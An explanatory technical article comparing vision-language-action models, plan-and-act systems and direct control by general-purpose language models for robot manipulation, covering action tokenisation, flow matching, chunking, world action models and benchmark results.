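# Vision-language-action models and plan-and-act systems for robot control

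## What a robot controller has to do, and where the designs divide

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, usually with one or two mechanical arms. The controller of such a robot is the software that turns sensor readings and a person's request into movement. For a long time, engineers wrote this software by hand. According to *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people break each job into steps and write code for the failures they can foresee, but the resulting program rarely works in a new setting.

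Since 2022, research groups have tried to hand much of this work to large neural networks trained on text and images. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and outputs text. Some groups train a VLM further on robot data until it outputs robot actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). Others use the VLM to plan and separate software to control the movement. Since September 2026, general-purpose models with no robot training have also chosen individual movements with some success.

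### A counter with four cups

A two-armed robot stands at a kitchen counter, with a sink on one side and a shelf on the other. Four cups are on the counter, two of them dirty. A person tells the robot to put the dirty cups in the sink and the clean ones on the shelf.

Each arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven *joints*. Many arms have six joints because an arm needs at least six to place its hand at any chosen position and angle. The hand at the end of the chain, here a two-fingered gripper, is called the *end effector*.

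An *observation* is everything the controller receives at one moment. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a simulated two-armed robot. Each observation contained three colour images (one from a head camera and one from each wrist), the 12 joint angles, and seven numbers for each gripper: three for its position, three for its rotation and one for how far it was open. An *action* is one command to the robot. It can specify either joint angles or the pose the gripper should reach.

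The motors turn the arm's joints, so a desired gripper pose has to be converted into joint angles. This calculation is called *inverse kinematics*. It may have several solutions (elbow up or elbow down), or none if the cup is out of reach. In its basic form it uses only the arm's geometry and can return angles that put the gripper inside the counter, so other software has to check for collisions.

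The *control frequency* is the number of commands the robot executes per second. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, recorded demonstrations at 25 hertz, or one command every 40 milliseconds. At that rate, a two-second reach towards a cup takes 50 commands, but the controller doesn't have to make a new decision for each one. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model specifies one gripper pose, and ordinary software fills in the path at 25 hertz. The control frequency can therefore differ from the rate at which the controller makes new decisions, and papers that report a single frequency do not always make clear which rate this is.

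A *policy* is any rule that maps observations to actions. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) write it as π: O → A, where O is the set of possible observations and A is the set of possible actions. A policy can be a trained network, a hand-written program, or a language model that outputs gripper poses.

Control is *open loop* when the controller fixes its commands in advance and *closed loop* when it observes the results and adjusts. If a cup slides two centimetres while the gripper descends, an open-loop controller still closes the gripper where the cup used to be. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models both ways on a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, the models received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to choose their whole sequence of commands in advance, without a camera. They generally struggled when they had no practice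 runs. In another task, the model commanded a turn, received the next camera frame, and could correct the turn if it had stopped short.

Most learned policies come from *imitation learning*, which uses recordings of someone doing the task as training data. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) defines as using demonstrations as supervised training data for the policy. For the real-robot half of their benchmark, Chen and colleagues had four operators move a "leader" arm while an identical arm copied it, and collected 100 demonstrations per task. Each recorded moment pairs an observation with the action the operator took, and the network learns to predict the action from the observation.

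### What the request demands

To carry out the sentence about the cups, the controller has to do three jobs. First, it has to work out what the person wants, which includes knowing that a coffee ring makes a cup dirty, that a printed pattern does not, and that "the clean ones" are cups and not plates. Second, it has to put the steps in order, so that it takes a clean cup out of a dirty one before putting the dirty one in the sink. Third, it has to control its contact with the cup, closing the fingers on the handle without tipping the cup and letting go once the base rests on the shelf.

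A robot can understand a task and still fail at the physical contact it requires. In a recorded episode of a Mahjong task from Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts.

Language models were already well suited to understanding instructions and ordering steps when they were first used in robotics. Much of what a planner needs to know about a chore such as washing up is in text people have written. But the plans also had to fit the room and the robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that, when asked for help with a spilled drink, suggests a vacuum cleaner though there is none in the scene. SayCan, the paper's planner, addressed this by restricting the model to skills the robot already had.

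Text contains much less information about contact. Hardly anyone writes down how far to close two fingers on a particular mug, or how the wrist should give when the mug touches the shelf. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) argue in *π0* that a VLM's understanding of physical interaction rests entirely on abstract descriptions, and that training on data from robots would fix this. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls generating movement the "dexterity problem" and judges that it held robots back more than planning did. The pattern predates language models. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make a computer play checkers at an adult level than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

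*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists the reasons researchers gave for keeping language models to planning: the models answered too slowly, had a poor sense of space, and understood too little about physical cause and effect. Berman and colleagues' measurements partly separate these problems. The team estimates that real-time balance on legs would take about 83 commands a second, and the models they ran without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4. A fixed arm does not need to balance, and the team paused the simulation between model calls, so slow answers did not affect the arm's results. The models still completed only 0 to 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, although they almost always made partial progress. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was given a pointer that it could move across the gripper camera's image to learn which object lay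 under it and how far away, its success on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty was in locating objects.

The older design, in which a language model plans and a trained policy moves the robot, is now one option among several. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general-purpose model commanding a simulated arm directly achieved 85.6% success on 120 household tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the public leaderboard.

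### Three ways to clear the counter

*End-to-end control* means that one trained system maps observations and an instruction to actions, without producing a plan that a person could read. The system is usually a VLA, a type that began with Google's RT-2 in 2023. In the example of the cups on the counter, the network receives the camera images, the joint angles and the instruction, and predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. π0, the VLA of Black and colleagues, predicts 50 actions at a time for robots running at up to 50 hertz, so a full chunk at that rate lasts one second. The network then receives new images and predicts another chunk. With each chunk, it determines internally whether the blue cup is dirty, which arm should take it and where the fingers should close, and an onlooker can infer these choices only from how the arm moves.

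Some VLAs combine a VLM with a smaller network that produces the motion. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still classes these as "monolithic" because the two parts exchange internal vectors. It reserves "hierarchical" for designs whose planner outputs something people can interpret, such as a subtask or a path, and whose parts engineers can train separately.

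A *plan-and-act system* has that readable step in the middle. A language model or VLM decides what to do next, and separate skills, programs or a learned policy carry it out. The intermediate aim passed between them is a *subgoal*. If the robot has ready-made skills, as with SayCan, the model might choose "put the blue cup in the sink". The skill then runs for some seconds under its own policy, at its own control frequency, and the model chooses again when it ends. Clearing the counter takes four such choices. The model picks the cups and their order, while the skills control how the fingers grip the handles.

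The planner can also write a program before the robot moves. The program might find every cup, check each for dirt, call a grasping function, and deliver the cup to one side or the other. It can use the cameras as it runs, but the model that wrote it is no longer involved, as Bagherieh and colleagues point out, and cannot change the strategy if a cup turns out to be stuck to the counter. Fu and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model receives the program's printed output and error messages, then writes another program in response. Most of their models performed better with this feedback, which closes the loop at the level of decisions whether or not the program itself uses the cameras.

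In *direct control by a general-purpose model*, a model with no robot fine-tuning chooses each motion target, and non-learned software executes it. Zhang and colleagues require that no learned policy stand between the model and the robot, and that the model's weights stay fixed. For the blue cup, the model might choose a pose for the right gripper ten centimetres above the rim. The software rejects the target if the arm cannot reach it, and otherwise plans a joint path and executes it at 25 hertz. The model then receives new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, and chooses the next pose.

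One model therefore decides which cups are dirty, which goes first and where the gripper should be, but it decides slowly. Zhang and colleagues allowed it 100 calls per attempt by default. In Bagherieh and colleagues' trials on a real arm, putting a Rubik's cube beside a bowl took 94 seconds on average. The arm moved for 22 of those seconds, and the model reasoned for the other 72.

### How much motion one decision covers

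The designs lie on a continuum and can be ordered by how much motion one decision of the language model covers. The counts below assume ten seconds of movement per cup at 25 hertz and seven gripper targets per cup (above it, down, close, lift, across, down, open).

| One decision covers | Decisions for four cups | What supplies the rest of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| A joint command | about 1,000 | Nothing beyond the motors' own control |
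| A gripper target | about 28 | Inverse kinematics and a path planner |
| A whole pick-and-place | 4 | A ready-made skill or a learned policy |
| A full program | 1 | The functions that the program calls |

VLAs are near the top of the table and predict commands in chunks, with tens of commands in each prediction. Direct control is in the gripper target row, and plan-and-act systems are in the lower rows.

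Further down the table, the language model has an easier job but can make the robot do fewer things. Fu and colleagues had 12 models write robot programs with different sets of functions. Average success rose steadily as they replaced low-level functions, such as a bare inverse-kinematics solver, with high-level ones that people had designed. Some of that success is due to the people who wrote the functions. High-level functions also rule out some actions. If a program can touch a cup only through a grasping function, it cannot nudge the cup away from the wall first. Berman and colleagues ran the same models at several levels, from commanding motor torques to steering a pretrained policy, and found that scores depended as much on the robot body and the interface as on the model. A claim that a model "can control a robot" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which commands it could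 give.

A large decision can still produce fine movement. For a piano-playing test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a single control program, revised over practice runs, that sent 45 joint values to two robot hands every 0.05 seconds.

In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) sort the field in a related way, by what the model outputs, such as a sentence, code, a path, an image of the goal or a raw action. They call all of these models VLAs, including SayCan. Zhang and colleagues take the conventional meaning to be narrower, covering only models fine-tuned to map robot observations to actions. The same system can therefore count as a VLA in one comparison and as an alternative to VLAs in another.

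### How benchmarks count success

Many of the numbers in this field come from three benchmarks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built LIBERO to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It tests them on simulated manipulation tasks, most often a standard set of 40. RoboDojo tests two-armed robots on 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, with the simulated ones grouped under generalization, memory, precision, long sequences of steps, and unfamiliar instructions. RoboLab-120 tests policies trained on real-world data on 120 simulated household pick-and-place tasks. Its designers, Yang and colleagues, wanted the tests to differ from the training data, and they object that LIBERO often uses nearly identical scenes for training and testing.

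The *success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. RoboDojo runs 50 trials of each simulated task, 2,100 in all, and gives its five task groups equal weight in the overall average. Since the memory group has six tasks and the generalization group twelve, each memory task counts twice as much as each generalization task.

A *partial-credit score* also counts progress. RoboLab splits a task into subtasks and each subtask into events (grasp, hover, drop, done), with equal weights unless the user changes them. Suppose the robot puts away three of four cups and loses the fourth just after grasping it. The success rate counts the trial as a failure, but the partial-credit score is (3 + ¼) / 4, or about 0.81.

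The two measures can differ widely. The VLA π0.5 has a success rate of 28.0% on RoboLab and a score of 0.43. A successful trial scores 1, so successes contribute 0.28 to the score. The remaining 0.15 comes from the 72% of trials that failed, which earned about a fifth of the available credit on average. Neither measure covers everything that happens during a trial. Yang and colleagues show an episode that counts as a success although the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake.

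## Turning camera images and an instruction into motor commands

A VLA has to convert camera pixels into tokens that its language model can process, then convert the tokens the model produces into numbers for the motors. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Pixels to Actions* that most earlier work changed how VLAs produce actions and left the visual part largely alone, so VLAs differ mainly on the output side.

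### Images, words and joint angles as tokens

A *token* is one slot in a model's input or output sequence. Inside the network, each token is a vector, which is 2,048 numbers long in π0's language model. A lookup table supplies one vector for each word or piece of a word in the instruction about the cups. The software cuts each image into square patches, and each patch becomes one token. The VLA in *M2Tok* (2026) uses a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 tokens per frame. At that setting, the robot's three cameras fill 768 tokens, and the instruction fills perhaps twenty.

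Most VLAs pass the patches through a *vision encoder*, a separate network pretrained on images that turns each patch into a vector describing its contents. A *projector* then converts these vectors to the width the language model expects. π0.5, the successor to π0, uses SigLIP as its encoder and Gemma as its language model, according to *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a VLA with two encoders side by side, SigLIP to capture what objects are and DINOv2 to capture spatial detail.

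The language model's layers then process the image and word tokens together. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token take in information from others. Each token has a *key*, which determines how much other tokens take from it, and a *value*, which is the information they take. After some layers, the vectors for the patches around the blue cup can reflect both the coffee ring and the word "dirty".

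Images show the arm's position only roughly, so the VLA also receives the joint angles. π0 multiplies the list of angles by a learned matrix to make one more token. The M2Tok model rounds each angle to one of 256 levels and gives each angle its own token.

π0 has two sets of weights. Images and words go through a VLM of three billion parameters. The joint state and the actions go through an *action expert*, a network of 300 million parameters that starts untrained. The two exchange information only through attention, and Black and colleagues restrict the direction. Image and word tokens cannot draw on the joint state or the actions, which the VLM never met in its original training. The joint state can draw on images and words, and the action tokens can draw on everything. Since nothing upstream depends on the actions, the network computes the keys and values for the observation once, stores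 them, and reruns only the small expert while it works out the movement. On a consumer graphics card, encoding three images takes 14 milliseconds, the pass over the observation 32, and ten passes of the expert 27.

*Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) separates the parts further by combining the outputs of the vision and language networks only inside the action network. The robot therefore re-encodes the instruction only when someone changes it, but the words and images cannot influence each other before they reach the action network.

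### Cutting each movement into bins

The first VLAs output actions as tokens, the same form they used for text. Google's RT-1 had divided movements into discrete bins in 2022, but it was not built on a VLM. RT-2 applied the method to VLMs a year later. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model with open weights, then used RT-2's method with small changes.

If the gripper's sideways movement, one of the numbers in the command, ranges from −5 to +5 cm, dividing that range into 256 equal bins gives steps of 0.39 mm. A movement of +1.30 cm falls into bin 161, counting from 0. Decoding returns the middle of that bin, 1.309 cm, so the error is about 0.09 mm. The largest error is half a bin, or just under 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for picking up a cup.

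The choice of range matters more. RT-2 set its range by the smallest and largest values in the training data, so a single faulty reading of +50 cm would stretch the range to 55 cm and each bin to 2.1 mm. OpenVLA's range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile, which keeps such outliers from widening the bins. Each bin also needs a token in the model's vocabulary. OpenVLA's language model had only 100 spare tokens, so its developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary.

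Each OpenVLA command consists of seven tokens: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction and generates the tokens one at a time, each based on those before it. Its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2. OpenVLA predicted one command at a time, at about 6 hertz.

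### Compressing the movement first

Sorting each number in a command into a bin and giving it one token fails when commands come quickly. A two-armed robot that takes 14 numbers per command at 50 hertz needs 700 tokens for one second of movement. Because consecutive commands are only 20 milliseconds apart, most of those tokens nearly repeat earlier ones.

In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect with a toy problem. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points, using 256 bins, and sampled the curve at 25 to 800 points. The network did well with few samples, but its error climbed steeply as the number rose, until the network just repeated its first value. The curves were no harder, but when each value almost equals the one before, copying the last token already gives a low training loss, so training does little to push the network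 towards learning the shape.

FAST compresses an action chunk much as JPEG compresses a picture. It scales each dimension to a range of roughly −1 to 1, then applies a *discrete cosine transform*, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves from slow to fast. It then multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to the nearest whole number. When the motion is smooth, most of the fast waves round to zero.

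Suppose four successive commands in one dimension are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With the standard scaling, the discrete cosine transform gives 0.30, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying these coefficients by 10 and rounding gives 3, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps returns 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use to merge frequent letter sequences into single tokens, then compresses the zeros and merges other common combinations. FAST lists the low-frequency coefficients of all dimensions first, so the network predicts the overall shape of a movement before its details.

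The table gives Pertsch and colleagues' token counts for one second of movement in two public collections of demonstrations (BridgeData V2 and DROID) and two tasks of their own.

| Data | Numbers per command | Commands per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a shirt | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

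FAST needs about 30 tokens per arm in most of the cases compared, whatever the control frequency. Policies trained on plain bins made no progress at clearing the table or folding the shirt, but training with FAST worked on both tasks. OpenVLA also folded the shirt much better with FAST in place of its bins, which suggests that the bins caused most of the problem, rather than the model.

### Generating a movement from noise

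A network can also output continuous numbers directly. The simplest training rule penalises the squared difference between the predicted action and the demonstrated one. This rule fails when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a cup. In half the demonstrations the operator moves the gripper 10 cm to the left of the bottle, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, which sends the gripper into the bottle.

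Binned actions can avoid this because the network assigns a probability to every bin. It can put half the probability on the left and half on the right, and the software then samples one of them. Flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators, does the same for continuous values. *ACG* (2025) credits both flow matching and diffusion with capturing this variety in human demonstrations.

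π0 produces its actions by flow matching. Let A be a demonstrated action chunk, ε a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two:

X = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0, X is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. In between it moves along a straight line with the constant velocity A − ε. The network v receives X, τ and the observation o, and learns to predict that velocity by minimising the loss

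L = E‖v(X, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

where E stands for the average over demonstrations, noise and τ. Black and colleagues draw low values of τ more often. There X is mostly noise, so the network has to work out from the observation alone roughly what to do, which they expected to be the hard part.

On the robot there is no demonstration to mix in. The action expert starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1, raising τ by δ each time:

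X ← X + δ · v(X, τ, o)

If an action is a single number, with a demonstrated value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At τ = 0.25, the mixture of noise and action is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. If the network predicts a velocity of 1.0 there, its loss is (1.2 − 1.0)² = 0.04. If it predicts 1.2 throughout, ten equal steps, each adding 0.12, take the value from −0.4 to 0.8.

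The π0 paper has a sign error in its training target. It prints the target as ε − A, but it starts from noise at τ = 0 and adds the velocity until τ = 1. With that target, the example would move by −0.12 a step and end at −1.6. OpenTau, an open-source library with an implementation of π0, also uses noise minus action, but this is consistent because its τ runs down from 1 (noise) to 0 (action) in negative steps. *πR²* (2026) and *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) run τ upwards and use A − ε, as above. Anyone who combines the training loss from one code base with the sampler from another should first check that both use the same convention.

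Flow matching also uses a squared-error loss, so it learns an average of the demonstrations, but only of those that fit the current X, and X soon fits one side better than the other. If the left-hand path around the bottle is coded as −1 and the right-hand path as +1, and both are equally common, the ideal velocity is (m − X)/(1 − τ), where m = tanh(τX/(1 − τ)²) is the average action given X. At τ = 0, m is 0 and every sample moves towards the middle. As τ grows, a slightly positive X becomes much more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, and m moves towards +1. In ten steps from a noise value of 0.5, X first falls to 0.35 at τ = 0.4, then rises to 1.00. From −0.5 it ends at −1.00, so the random starting value determines the side.

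Pertsch and colleagues trained π0 with both FAST action tokens and flow matching. The FAST version matched the flow-matching version's performance with a fifth of the GPU hours and followed instructions more closely on DROID tasks. It was slower on the robot, taking about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk of actions, compared with 100 for flow matching. The FAST version produces 30 to 60 tokens in sequence, each with a pass through the full language model, while flow matching runs the small action expert ten times.

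Later models from the same company, Physical Intelligence, use both methods. *π*0.6* (2025) describes π0.6, in which the VLM learns to predict FAST tokens while an action expert of 860 million parameters generates the continuous commands. Training does not use the expert's errors to update the VLM. Other groups have kept working on tokens. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) keeps OpenVLA's bins but fills in a whole chunk in parallel, and *FASTer* (2025) replaces the cosine transform with a learned compressor and produces tokens in blocks. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts flow matching from the commands the robot has just executed instead of from random noise.

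RT-2 and OpenVLA are now mostly of historical interest. In a LIBERO comparison that Fan and colleagues compiled, OpenVLA averages 76.5% and π0.5 96.8%.

### Moving for half a second without looking

π0 predicts in chunks partly because one prediction takes 73 milliseconds and a 50-hertz robot needs a command every 20. Chunks also keep the movement consistent. A policy that chose a side of the bottle afresh at every command could start left, switch to the right, and get nowhere. Pertsch and colleagues add that chunks reduce compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the robot into positions that its training data does not cover.

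The drawback of chunking is that control is open loop within each chunk, since later observations don't affect its actions, as *ReinFlow* (2025) points out. On their 50-hertz robots, Black and colleagues run 25 of a chunk's 50 commands, or half a second of motion, before predicting again. On their 20-hertz robots, they run 16 commands, or 0.8 seconds of motion. A cup rolling at 10 cm per second travels 5 cm in half a second. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes chunking as improving consistency over time but reducing reactivity.

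Running fewer commands from each chunk shortens the blind period, but it also lets the policy switch plans more often. Black and colleagues tried blending overlapping chunks and found that performance got worse. One possible reason is that if one chunk steers the arm to the left of the bottle and the next steers it to the right, a blend of the two steers it into the bottle. Other groups have the network compute the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one.

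### Predicting the video along with the actions

A VLM learns mostly from still images and text. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches a model what things are but little about how they move. A robot controlled by a VLA can carry a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because its web data includes Taylor Swift and its robot data includes carrying, but it cannot untie a shoelace unless someone has demonstrated how.

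A *world action model* predicts future images, or some other form of the future state, together with actions. Ye and colleagues' model, DreamZero, starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters and splits the problem in two:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | video, past)

The first factor is video prediction, which the generator has already learned from web video. The second is *inverse dynamics*, working out the commands that would take the robot from one image to the next. The instruction matters only for the first factor, because once the video shows a cup moving to the sink, the commands follow from the images and the joint state. DreamZero handles both factors in one network, using flow matching on the video and actions together. After the robot executes a chunk of actions, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors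 in the video do not accumulate.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot, then tested them in new places with new objects. On familiar tasks, DreamZero's average score, which includes credit for partly completed tasks, was 62.2%. The best VLA scored 27.4%, even though it had also trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots. On ten tasks absent from the training recordings, such as ironing and shaking hands, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. On 20 tasks with verbs missing from the DROID data, DreamZero succeeded in nine of 40 trials (22.5%), GR00T N1.6 in five (12.5%) and π0.5 in three (7.5%).

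Some of DreamZero's lead may come from its size, because it is several times larger than π0.5 and the team matched the number and size of training steps but not the computation in each step. Other evidence suggests that video prediction itself helps. *From Video to Control* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM controlled robots less well when its developers removed video prediction from training. Most of DreamZero's failures also began with a wrong video prediction, which the arm then carried out accurately.

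The advantage narrowed once task-specific data was available. After fine-tuning on 33 hours of shirt folding and 40 hours of table clearing, DreamZero was about level with the pretrained VLAs on those tasks. It led clearly only at packing fruit, with 12 hours of data. It can improve further by training on video without recorded commands. Between 10 and 20 minutes of footage of people or another robot raised its score on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms. Its main drawback is speed. A plain implementation took 5.7 seconds per chunk, and reaching 150 milliseconds required extensive optimisation.

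*Cosmos Policy* (2026) adds actions to a video generator without adding a separate action network. Such generators compress video into *latent frames*, which are blocks of numbers. The method inserts blank frames into the sequence and overwrites them with repeated copies of the action chunk, the joint state, and a value estimating how well the attempt will go. The generator then learns to remove noise from these frames as it does from pictures. The robot can use the value to compare possible futures before acting. But everything happens inside the learned sequence, as *From Video to Control* notes, so engineers need a separate check for contact forces or safety limits.

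Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, object to building a robot model from a video generator. Generators for digital content learn to reproduce appearance, and they use later frames to generate earlier ones, which a robot acting in real time cannot do. Their model, LingBot-VA 2.0, is trained from scratch and predicts only forwards in time. Its compressed frames must also match the features of an image-understanding model, so that they represent meaning as well as appearance.

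LingBot-VA 2.0 uses two small networks to learn about actions from unlabelled web video. One summarises the change between two successive frames in a short vector, the *latent action*, and the other reconstructs the later frame from the earlier frame and that vector. The vector is too short to hold a whole frame, so training favours recording what changed. A moving camera also changes the frame, so not every latent action corresponds to a hand movement. The model also predicts several chunks ahead, because the next chunk of video looks so much like the current one that copying the current one would score well. Fine bins have the same problem at high frequencies. LingBot-VA 2.0 can learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations.

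### Removing the image encoder

OpenVLA's developers found that they had to keep training the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, and suspected that the pretrained version lacked the fine spatial detail needed to control a gripper. In November 2026 Fan and colleagues published NEO-VLA, which has no separate encoder. A few small convolutional layers turn each square of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and a 40-layer backbone with two billion parameters processes these tokens together with the words of the instruction. An action expert then generates 30-step action chunks by flow matching.

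Each layer of the expert attends to the keys and values of one chosen backbone layer, so the team could vary which backbone layers the expert used. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in percent, from 2,000 trials per setting. "Frozen" means the team trained only the expert on robot data.

| Backbone layers the expert reads | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| First 28 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| 28 spread over all 40 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
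| Last 28 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| First 14 | 93.6 | not tested |
| Last 14 | 89.6 | not tested |

The fairest comparison is between the spread layers and the last 28, since both settings keep the whole backbone and use an expert of the same size. Access to early layers adds about four points with a frozen backbone and three with a fine-tuned one. The settings that use only the first layers also remove the rest of the backbone, so they change two things at once. They are still of practical interest because a frozen model with 26 of its 40 layers removed scored 93.6%.

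The team also altered the expert's inputs one layer at a time, replacing the keys and values from one backbone layer with those from a different scene and task. They then measured the resulting error in the predicted gripper movement. Swaps in layers 0 to 10 caused the largest errors. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the errors came from the wrong content. Hiding the wrist camera's image had the most effect around layers 6 to 10, and hiding the instruction had the most effect at layer 0.

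It is less clear whether removing the encoder caused the improvement. With frozen backbones and the same robot data, NEO-VLA scored 90.9%, against 79.5% for Qwen3-VL and 84.5% for the larger Gemma 3, both of which have encoders. Fine-tuning cut the gap to about four points. But the three backbones had different pretraining, and Fan and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the whole gain to removing the encoder. When they let the expert read the intermediate layers of Qwen3-VL's encoder, its score with a frozen backbone fell to 64.9%, so access to early visual features does not always help. One difference is that NEO-VLA's early layers process the image together with the instruction, whereas a separate encoder receives only the image.

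All of these ablations use LIBERO, where training and test scenes can be nearly identical. On three real tasks with 20 trials each, NEO-VLA succeeded 12, 17 and 13 times, and π0.5 succeeded 10, 14 and 13 times. These differences are too small to show which model is better. On a variant of LIBERO with the objects moved to new positions, NEO-VLA succeeded 3.0% of the time and π0.5 20.8%.

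## Training a VLA without losing what the base model knew

A VLA usually starts as a VLM that can already tell a dirty cup from a clean one. Its developers train it on demonstrations from many robots, fine-tune it on the robot it will control, and sometimes train it again on that robot's own attempts. Each stage improves control of the arm but can erase part of what the VLM learned from images and text.

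### From web images to one robot's task

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes MR0, a VLA that went through all of these stages. The robotics team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, started from Qwen3.5-4B, a VLM with four billion parameters. They collected 147 million image-text samples and 15,060 hours of robot recordings. Half of those hours are licensed recordings of real robots, about a fifth are public ones, and the rest come from simulation.

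The recordings cover 12 types of robot, which store their movements in different formats. The team trimmed idle time from both ends of each recording, removed data in which the logged gripper position did not match the joint angles, and cut damaged video. They then rewrote every action as ten numbers per arm (three for position, six for rotation and one for the gripper), usually measured from a point between the robot's shoulders. The same numbers therefore describe the same gripper pose on different robots.

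The MR0 team first trained the model for 500,000 steps on 256 GPUs to predict FAST action tokens and answer questions about images. They then replaced the token output with a new flow-matching network and trained the model on continuous actions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the target robot, with 200 to 500 demonstrations per task.

The table compares the robot data used to train four recent models. The figures for InternW0-Δ and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 come from the MR0 team's own comparison. Physical Intelligence gives only "tens of thousands of hours" for *π*0.6*.

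| Model | Hours of robot data | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| NEO-VLA | 9,927 | Nine public collections, with in-house data added later |
| MR0 | 15,060 | Half licensed, half public |
| InternW0-Δ | About 23,100 | Includes 5,634 hours generated from human demonstrations |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Mostly recorded with hand-held grippers |

Developers also choose how often to sample from each data source. Simulation makes up 42% of the stored moments in NEO-VLA's collection, but Fan and colleagues drew only 15% of their training samples from simulation.

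More hours of training data do not guarantee a higher success rate. On RoboDojo, MR0 succeeded in 15.7% of trials and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which had far more data, in 13.9%. But MR0's lead comes almost entirely from the memory tasks, for which the Meituan team had given it an image of the starting scene and 20 seconds of motion history. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 did better on generalization (17.0% against 10.5%), precision (18.8% against 11.2%) and long sequences of steps (23.7% against 13.9%), so the extra data may well have helped there.

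### Why training on actions erodes language

When a VLA trains only on actions, the loss measures only errors in the predicted movement. Training adjusts weights to reduce those errors, including weights the VLM needed to name objects or describe a scene, and the loss doesn't penalise damage to those abilities. According to *StarVLA* (2026), a VLM trained this way tends to forget visual and language skills within thousands of steps.

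Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues found in *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) that a VLA can lose most of its base model's ability to answer questions about images. They compared PaliGemma, the VLM on which Physical Intelligence built its early VLAs, with two of those VLAs, π0-FAST and π0.5. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, π0-FAST 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%. On questions about the attributes of objects in robot scenes, PaliGemma scored 32.4%, π0-FAST 3.8% and π0.5 zero. π0.5 scored this low even though its training had included image-text data.

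A model's visual knowledge could survive in a form that the action expert can use, even if the model can no longer express it in words. Since a robot does not have to answer questions about photographs, a better test is whether it performs worse after the model's language ability has declined.

### Mixing in images and text

Fan and colleagues ran such a test on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. They fine-tuned two versions of NEO-VLA on demonstrations in clean scenes, one on actions alone and the other on actions mixed with general image-text data. In test scenes with altered backgrounds, lighting and clutter, the mixed version succeeded in 69.4% of trials and the action-only version in 10.7%.

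The mixed version also stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original scores, or beat them, on five tests of image understanding, while the action-only version could no longer produce valid text. The 59-point gap between the two versions is large, but it covers only the altered scenes, so some of it may be because the action-only version was worse at the tasks themselves.

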